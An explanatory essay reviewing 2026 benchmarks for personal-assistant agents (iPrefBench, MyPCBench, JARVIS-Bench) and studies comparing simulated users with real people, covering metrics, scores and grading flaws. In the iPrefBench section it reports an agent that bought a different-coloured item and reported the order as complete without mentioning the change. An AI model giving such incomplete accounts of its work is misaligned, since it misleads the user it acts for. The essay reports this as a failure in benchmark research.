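Ratings show how users felt about what an assistant did, but not whether it should have looked something up or asked a question first. To test that, a developer needs requests that leave out known details and a user who can supply them. *iPrefBench*, which researchers at Ohio State University and Apple published in October 2026, contains 130 such requests on a simulated iPhone.

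All the requests come from one fictional user, Jordan Avery. The phone has working imitations of 26 everyday apps, and Avery has a history of 3,051 events in them, such as bank transfers, messages and restaurant bookings. The agent receives the whole history as text before it starts. It can tap, type and swipe, and it can also send Avery a question.

### A table for tomorrow

For example, the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out three details. The restaurant is inferable, because the user's past bookings show which one is meant. The time and party size are ask-only, because they depend on tomorrow's occasion and only the user can supply them. The designers gave every missing detail one of these two labels and one correct value. Suppose the correct values here are Harborline Seafood, half past seven and four people.

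Claude Sonnet 5 plays Avery, the simulated user. It has a hidden profile and a note with the time and party size, and it is told to answer only what the agent asks, so an agent that asks only about the time won't learn the party size. The designers read 89 of these exchanges and found that the simulated user kept to its script in 86, though this doesn't show whether a real person would answer the same way.

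A model judge then grades the attempt with a rubric that scores completing the operation separately from meeting this user's preferences. One criterion is whether the agent made a reservation. Three others are whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size. If the agent books Harborline Seafood but accepts the app's suggestion of seven o'clock for two, it gets full marks for the operation and one out of three for the personal choices. The attempt fails because success requires meeting every criterion.

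### Counting the questions

An agent could get the booking right by asking about everything, or by guessing the time and being lucky. *iPrefBench* therefore also scores the questions. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its requests for information that covered a new ask-only detail:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

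For task $t$, $U_t$ is the set of ask-only details, $E_t$ is the subset the agent asked about, and $Q_t$ is the list of everything the agent asked for, including repeats.

Suppose the agent asks "Which restaurant do you mean, and what time?" and later asks for the time again. That makes three requests. The restaurant was already in the history and the last request is a repeat, so only the first request for the time covered a new ask-only detail. Precision is 1/3. Recall is 1/2 because the agent never asked about the party size. If it had asked only "What time, and for how many people?", precision and recall would both have been 1.

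### Good at booking, poor at asking

The table gives the results for five of the seven agents, in percent.

| Agent | Operations | Inferable choices | Ask-only choices | Tasks completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
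| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the operations but completed only 47.7% of the tasks. Going by the percentages, the tasks contain 113 ask-only details, which the model could get only by asking the user. Opus 5 made 76 requests for information, and 50 of them covered a new ask-only detail. It never asked about the other 63 details, and the graders considered the remaining 26 requests unnecessary.

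Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of the ask-only choices right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but some of the right choices almost certainly came from guesses or from the apps' default values. The designers tried to prevent this by choosing correct values that differ from the defaults where possible.

The designers also reviewed every failed attempt by Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84% of each model's failures included a mistake about a personal choice. In some cases, the agent never noticed the choice. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", kept the dates that the app had already filled in. In others, the agent noticed the gap and guessed, for example by ordering a car for at most four people for the user's group of five. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking, then found reasons to guess instead.

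When the agents did ask, their questions were nearly always clear and answerable, so better wording would not help much. Qwen3.8-27B made 35% of the inferable choices correctly without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and adding the rest of the history brought no further gain. More history didn't help the agents recognise when to ask, and Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the history grew. A long record seems to make an agent more likely to assume things the record doesn't contain.

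### Adding a round of questions

The agents' standard instructions already told them to ask the user about any detail that mattered and that they couldn't determine from the history. The designers then added a step for two of the models. Before using the phone, these models had to compare the request with the history, list the details they couldn't determine, and ask about each one.

| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with added step | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with added step |
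|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only choices right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable choices right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

With the extra step, Sonnet 5 completed more tasks than Opus 5 did without it. The models could evidently identify most of the gaps when prompted to look for them, but often missed them during a task.

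Sonnet 5's unnecessary requests rose from about 19 to 130, an average of one per task, and it completed 19 more tasks. It therefore made roughly six additional unnecessary requests for each additional success. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figure is between three and four. By the logic of Horvitz's thresholds for asking, whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes: six needless questions may be worth asking to avoid booking a flight on the wrong day, but not to avoid the wrong table at a restaurant.

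The step barely improved Sonnet 5's inferable choices. About a quarter were still wrong, which helps explain why it failed 46% of the tasks even after asking about most of what it needed to know.

### When the usual choice no longer applies

In 34 of the tasks, following the user's long-term habit leads to the wrong result. In 11 of these, the request overrides the habit, for instance when someone who normally takes the cheapest car asks for a premium one for a special trip. In another 10, the habit has changed. For example, Avery used to run in the morning but switched to cycling in the last month. An agent asked to record "my usual morning workout" followed the outdated pattern and started recording a run.

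On both groups of tasks, the agents made worse personal choices than they did on average across the benchmark, but their operations did not decline similarly. The size of the drop is uncertain because each group has so few tasks. The drop is consistent with the results for PAHF, the note-keeping agent, which needed corrections to detect that a confident belief was out of date.

In the remaining 13 tasks, the preferred option is unavailable. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual in these tasks, and every agent got more of the ask-only choices right. An empty search result is hard to overlook, but nothing on the screen indicates that the agent doesn't know the party size.

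Even so, some agents handled unavailable items badly. Avery wanted to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler, which was out of stock, and would have accepted a black one. One agent bought a pink one and reported the order as complete without mentioning the colour. Another agent couldn't find a steak and tried ten different searches until it ran out of steps, although Avery would have accepted a different cut from another shop. The unreported substitution is probably worse for a user than getting nothing, but both count as failed tasks.

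### One person's whole computer

*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to search for the user's history instead of receiving all of it. It uses a simulated Linux desktop with the records of Michael Scott, the office manager from the American comedy series *The Office*. The records include 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions, and are spread across 17 web apps in which Scott is already logged in. One trip has matching records in several places, such as a flight booking, a card payment and a calendar entry.

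The requests are closer to real use than Avery's. Jang and colleagues read 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased requests from the online community of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that OpenClaw-RL trains. They dropped duplicates and requests the simulation couldn't support, and rewrote the rest to fit Scott's life. The resulting 184 tasks range from sending a colleague $100 to working out whether Scott can afford two holidays four weeks apart.

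The agent cannot ask the user anything, so every missing detail must either be in the records or be one the grading leaves open. Of six models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, fully solving 55.4% of the tasks.

### What the rubrics can see

Each task has between 3 and 13 criteria. A model judge checks each one separately against the agent's actions and screenshots from the whole attempt. This works well for tasks that leave a visible result, such as a payment with the right recipient and note, or a saved spreadsheet. It also works for questions about the user's habits when the answer can be calculated. If Scott asks what he usually tips on food deliveries, the judge can compare the reply with his order history.

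Some criteria also require the agent to work visibly in a particular app. In one task, Claude read the data from a project-planning app by sending commands to it directly, and the judge failed Claude because it never opened the three projects on screen. If Scott only wanted the information, he wouldn't care how the agent got it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of problem among the general weaknesses of such tests. Evaluators can reject valid alternatives, and recorded screenshots can miss the decisive moment.

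The judging is also less well validated here than in *iPrefBench*, whose judge matched human verdicts on task success in 97% of cases in a sample of 100 attempts. Jang and colleagues rely on a check of the same grading method that was done for an earlier benchmark.

### Why long tasks fail

Opus 4.6 fully solved 66% of the tasks that involve a single app but only 36% of those that involve seven or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 46% to 14%. GPT-5.5 solved just one of the 22 tasks that involve seven or more apps.

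Part of the decline comes from requiring every criterion to be met, since a longer task gives more chances to miss one. But the misses seem to cluster, with some attempts meeting every criterion and others missing several. Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the available credit on average. If it had passed each criterion independently with that probability, it would have fully solved only about 27% of tasks with the average of 6.5 criteria, but it solved twice as many.

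The causes fit this pattern. Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations for failed criteria into five groups:

| Cause | Failed criteria |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped before finishing | 354 |
| It never opened a required app | 323 |
| It gave up after an error or slow page | 129 |
| It left a file unsaved or incomplete | 47 |
| It invented information about Scott | 31 |

In one task, an agent visited nine apps but never opened the one it needed for a restaurant reservation. An agent that stops early or skips an app fails every criterion that depends on the missing work.

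Invented personal information accounts for under 4% of these failures. Opus 4.6 also fully solved 9 of the 11 tasks that rely on a habit the user hasn't stated, such as their usual tip, which is better than its average. A low score on this benchmark is therefore mostly evidence that an agent has trouble finishing long tasks, and only weak evidence that it misunderstands its user.

### Scores since June

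Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings dated 15 July, puts Claude Opus 4.8 first with 62.0%. It also gives models from the original test higher scores than before. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 39.1% to 50.5% and Opus 4.6 from 55.4% to 58.2%, but the average number of steps for each stayed the same. Most likely, the benchmark's maintainers regraded the same attempts. If so, a change in grading raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 11 points, which is more than the gap between many of the models on the list.

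Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the result for Opus 4.8 in *Qwen-CUA*. They allowed it 200 turns instead of 100 and no command line. Their own agent, Qwen-CUA, scored 58.7%. When they gave it a command line as well, it needed fewer turns but scored only 55.1%. They attribute the lower score to the model switching between tools at the wrong moments. The criteria that require visible work in an app may also have lowered the score.

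The most recent result is much higher, but it measures partial credit rather than the share of tasks fully solved. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 38 tasks chosen to represent the full set of 184, and it earned 93.6% of the available credit. In June, Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the credit on all 184 tasks. Partial credit can be far higher than the share of tasks solved. Opus 4.8, for example, earned 88.8% of the credit but fully solved 62.0% of the tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the field needs harder tasks.

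This progress doesn't show that agents have learned when to ask questions, because MyPCBench doesn't let them ask any. *iPrefBench* tested seven agents, none from OpenAI, so we don't know how GPT-6 Astra would do on it.

### One correct value for each detail

Because every missing detail has one correct value, a judge can mark the party size as right or wrong, and the designers can calculate recall and precision. Having one correct value also makes such tasks usable for training. Bai and colleagues already train Qwen-CUA on tasks in which a simulated user holds the missing information and reveals it only when the agent asks. Their reward depends on the final state of the apps, so a question raises the reward only if it leads to the right result. However, as they describe it, the reward includes no penalty for needless questions.

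The method works less well for requests that have several acceptable answers. When the evidence for a habit in Avery's history was weak or mixed, the reviewers of *iPrefBench* changed the history until it supported a clear preference. This leaves out close cases, as do the clear winners in CalConflictBench. Someone might go to Harborline Seafood with clients about as often as they go to a noodle bar with friends. A good assistant would ask which one the user means, or offer both, but a test with clear habits can't reward it for recognising that the history is inconclusive. The same applies to a user who says half past seven but would be just as happy with a quarter to eight.

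Precision has a related weakness, because any question about an inferable detail counts as unnecessary. Many people would want the assistant to confirm that they still prefer an aisle seat before booking a non-refundable flight, even if their history makes the preference clear. Some of the 26 Opus 5 requests counted as unnecessary may have been sensible precautions.

Some of the values marked correct are also debatable. In one task, Avery asks for a table at a nice Japanese restaurant, and the hidden party size is three. The agent lost a point for not requesting seats at the bar, as Avery usually does at such places. But the earlier bar bookings in the published example were for two people, and a group of three may well prefer a table because it is hard to talk along a bar.

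Each benchmark also has only one user. An agent that scores well might be good at learning what people want, or its general assumptions might happen to suit Avery. With Scott, the agent may also be able to identify some of his relationships without opening an email, because language models' training data probably includes a great deal about *The Office*. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose depth over a variety of users. Their software generates the whole desktop from a single file describing the person, so they could add a second user with the opposite habits fairly easily, though they would need new criteria for every task where the right answer differs.

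## Testing against real people's records

*iPrefBench* and MyPCBench each have one fictional user, and their designers decided what that user wanted. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from real people, who logged their daily lives and answered a survey about themselves. Its test, JARVIS-Bench, measures how well a model can predict the survey answers from the logs.

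### A month of logs and 100 questions

Participants used a phone app to record meals, work, shopping, travel, entertainment and sleep, with optional photographs and notes on their mood. They could also flag moments when they would have liked an assistant's help and say why. Each person wrote a short self-description and answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences. Seventy people enrolled, and the test uses the 42 who kept logs for 28 to 44 days and passed the later checks.

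The logs have gaps because few people record every errand. A language model therefore adds invented events until about half of each person's roughly 440 events are synthetic. It reads the self-description and all 100 survey answers, then summarises the person's preferences without naming any question or option. It uses that summary to plan each day, decide which invented events should hint at which preferences, and write the events. For someone whose answers suggest they hate interrupting their work, it might add a late dinner after a long afternoon at the desk. The real entries stay unchanged, and each participant has to confirm that the result feels like a plausible stretch of their own life.

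### Five levels of memory

The models answer the same 100 questions with more and more information about the person. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 35.0% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| The first 14 days | 51.2% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| All days | 55.0% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All days and the self-description | 58.9% | 53.9% | 40.3% |
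| All of this and the summary of the survey answers | 73.2% | 67.5% | 50.0% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 54 models on both the full record and the last level, although GPT-6.1 Sol was so close that the difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra gained 20 points from the full record, 16 of them from the first two weeks. The small Qwen model, however, did worse with the full record than with none.

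The last level is a limit that no real assistant could reach this way, because the extra hints come from the answers. The hints are deliberately vague, and even with them GPT-6 Astra got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Averaged over all models, the full record raised accuracy from 34.8% to 47.2%, and the self-description added another 3.5 points. Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that records of behaviour contribute much more than descriptions of the person. But they tested the description only in addition to a full record, never alone, and the record may already have contained some of the same information.

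### How much the real events contributed

The invented events are a bigger problem for that conclusion. As a check, Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed them and tested four models on the real entries alone.

| Model | No record | Real events only | Real and synthetic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
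| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 14.4 points from the full record, and 11 of them depended on events that another model had made up. Most of the accuracy added by these events probably came from the survey answers used to score the test. The model that wrote the events had a summary of those answers, along with the person's logs and self-description, so the events could reveal nothing else about the person. The tested models already had the logs. This makes it hard to accept Zhang, Huang and colleagues' argument that the synthetic events strengthen a signal that the real ones already contain.

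So the 55.0% score likely overstates how much GPT-6 Astra could learn from a real month of someone's life. The published results don't include its score on real events alone.

The comparison between recorded behaviour and self-description also comes out differently on real data. Real entries raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 3.4 points over its score without a record, while adding the self-description to the full record raised it by 4.8 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the entries added more (4.9 points) than the self-description did (2.6 points). The two sources may be about equally useful.

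In another check, a model from a different company rewrote the synthetic events for 15 participants. Scores at the last level moved by up to 4.7 points, but the ranking of five models stayed the same. This is decent evidence that the benchmark doesn't favour models that write like its generator. It provides little evidence about the leak, because the rewriting model also worked from the survey answers.

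### Predicting when someone wants help

For the flagged moments, ten models had to look at a person's entries for a day, with all earlier days as background, and predict which ones came with a request for help. Zhang, Huang and colleagues scored them with $F_1$, which combines precision (here, the share of offers that the person wanted) and recall (the share of wanted moments that the model found):

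$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best model working from text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had an $F_1$ of 70.5% over all 254 entries. People had wanted help in 111 of them, so an assistant that offered help every time would have a precision of 44%, a recall of 100% and an $F_1$ of 61%. Four of the ten models did no better than that. Even when a model was right that someone wanted help, it often gave the wrong reason. The models' reasons matched the person's own at most 40% of the time, according to a model judge that agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 46 of 48 examples.

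The task would be harder for an assistant in daily use, because the test includes only days with at least one explained request, and people flagged only about 5% of all their real entries. Suppose a model reached its 70.5% by catching 90% of the moments when people wanted help. It would then also have offered help in about half of the others. At the same rates, it would make 45 welcome offers and about 480 unwanted ones over 1,000 ordinary entries, and people tend to switch off an assistant like that. Days without any request may be easier to recognise, which would reduce the number of unwanted offers.

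Only 15 participants supplied these entries, and the ten models don't include GPT-6 Astra or any other recent frontier model.

### Survey answers as the answer key

People don't always do what they say they prefer. A participant might tick "cook at home" in the survey while the log shows takeaway four nights a week. An assistant should probably go by the log when asked to arrange tonight's dinner, but by the survey when asked to plan healthier meals. JARVIS-Bench counts only the survey answer as correct, so it would mark a model wrong for reading the log accurately. The synthetic events could also hide the contradiction, because their writer would tend to invent home-cooked dinners.

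The cohort is small and unusual. Three quarters of the participants live in the United States, most go to bed very late, and all were willing to log their lives for a month. Of the 28 people excluded from the data, 14 had logged too little, six hadn't finished the survey and eight hadn't confirmed that their assembled record was plausible. Leaving out those eight makes sense as quality control, but it may have removed the people who are hardest for language models to imitate.

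Zhang, Huang and colleagues treat 100% as the achievable score because participants define their own right answers. But the same person may answer differently next month, and they didn't repeat the survey. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), participants answered questions from 17 tasks a second time, and their new answers matched the old ones with an average accuracy of 81.7%, with partial credit for numbers that were close. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) explains that 16 of these tasks were classic experiments on biases in judgement and one was about prices. Everyday preferences might therefore be more or less stable than these answers.

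Researchers judge a model's accuracy relative to such figures. Models of the same participants reached 71.7% accuracy, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives as about 87.7% of the participants' own consistency.

A person's consistency isn't quite a ceiling, though, because both of their answers can be slips. Suppose someone gives the answer that reflects their lasting preference with probability $q$, and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. The probability that two surveys agree is

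$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{3}$$

If $q$ is 0.9, a person gives the same answer in both surveys 81% of the time. A model that always predicted their lasting preference would match either survey 90% of the time. If this were true of the JARVIS-Bench participants, the best possible score would be about 90%, and GPT-6 Astra's 73.2% would be 17 points below that, rather than 27 points below 100%.

### The same assistant with people and with simulated users

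Logs record what people did, but not how they would have reacted to an assistant. Most of the systems in earlier sections got those reactions from simulated users. Several studies have tested the same assistants with both simulated users and real people.

One of these studies uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the test's 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and 77.8% of the time with the model that gave the highest rate.

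The simulated customers made the assistant's job easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong and gave the conversation higher ratings afterwards. Telling one of them to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic and others less so, and reduced its overall resemblance to people.

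Some of the gap may exist because the people were acting too. A paid participant who misreads the instructions can make the agent fail without behaving more like a real customer.

The automatic check, a verifiable reward that compares the final state of the database with the expected one, also had problems. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

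Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with real people as well as overestimate it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39%. The first result is partly due to chance, since tasks chosen for five failures in a row include some where the agent was just unlucky, but the second is harder to explain that way.

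The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed this difference.

### Whether the rankings survive

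A developer choosing between two assistants may not mind if simulated users are too generous, as long as they are equally generous to both. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do. They ranked nine agents that build things such as apps and designs, first by real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent, then by the reactions of simulated users from each of six simulators. Guessing would put 18 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as real users did. The best simulator matched real users on 30 pairs, and the one that scored highest for overall realism matched them on only 26.

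The transcripts suggest that simulated users can make a weak agent look much like a strong one by doing part of the work themselves or accepting results with work missing. In one task, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another, the simulated user found the bug in the agent's program and told it which line to fix, while the real user had only complained that it wasn't updating.

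*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails. On the mathematics problems, simulated users without profiles wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote 16. Detailed profiles of each person's habits made the simulated users write shorter messages and brought the resulting ratings closer to people's. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people.

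This is the best argument for simulation, and a good one for comparing assistants in bulk. But Dou and colleagues wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulated user then re-enacted, and a developer has no such conversation for a new user. The correlations also describe averages over groups of conversations. When two people used the same assistant for the same kind of document, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time, so an average does little to predict whether a particular person will be happy.

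The gap can carry over into training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports on assistants trained with different simulated users and then tested with people. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model failed, which the researchers attribute to the unrealistic user behaviour it had learned to expect.

Mistakes like this matter most where people rely on the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model's help. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted this. Although the models are old, a more knowledgeable one wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because the failure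 lay largely in the conversation between person and model.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.

### What a field test would need

None of these studies tests an assistant on real people's decisions. To do this with invitations like the clashing one, researchers would first need consent, and the owner of the inbox can't give it for everyone who has written to them. JARVIS-Bench removed dates, surnames and precise locations before release, but an email thread is harder to disguise. Running the assistant on the participant's own computer and collecting only the scores would avoid most of the privacy problem.

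The researchers would then have to hide the participant's decisions from the assistant. For each old invitation, they would restore the inbox and calendar to the minute before the participant answered, removing later messages such as "sorry you can't make it" that would reveal the decision. They would then ask the assistant what it would do, without letting it act. This method needs no invented events, and it compares the assistant's answer with what the participant did rather than what they said in a survey.

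A person's recorded decision may have been a mistake. Some weeks later, participants should therefore see their own decision next to the assistant's, in random order, and say which they would now choose. They will sometimes recognise their own and defend it. They also can't know how a client would have reacted to an email that was never sent, so this second judgement corrects only the mistakes that have become obvious.

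Finally, participants should decide some of the old invitations again, with the same information as before. If they do this too soon, they will remember their first answers, and if they wait too long, their preferences may have changed. Suppose each invitation has four possible responses, and a participant makes the same choice in 40 of 50 repeated decisions, or 80%. By the formula above, an assistant that knew their lasting preferences would match about 89% of the original decisions. An assistant that matched 78% would be 11 points short of the best possible score, and the participant's own inconsistency would account for the other 11. With only 50 repeats, one person's 80% could easily be off by ten points, so researchers would have to pool many participants or ask each of them to repeat many more decisions.
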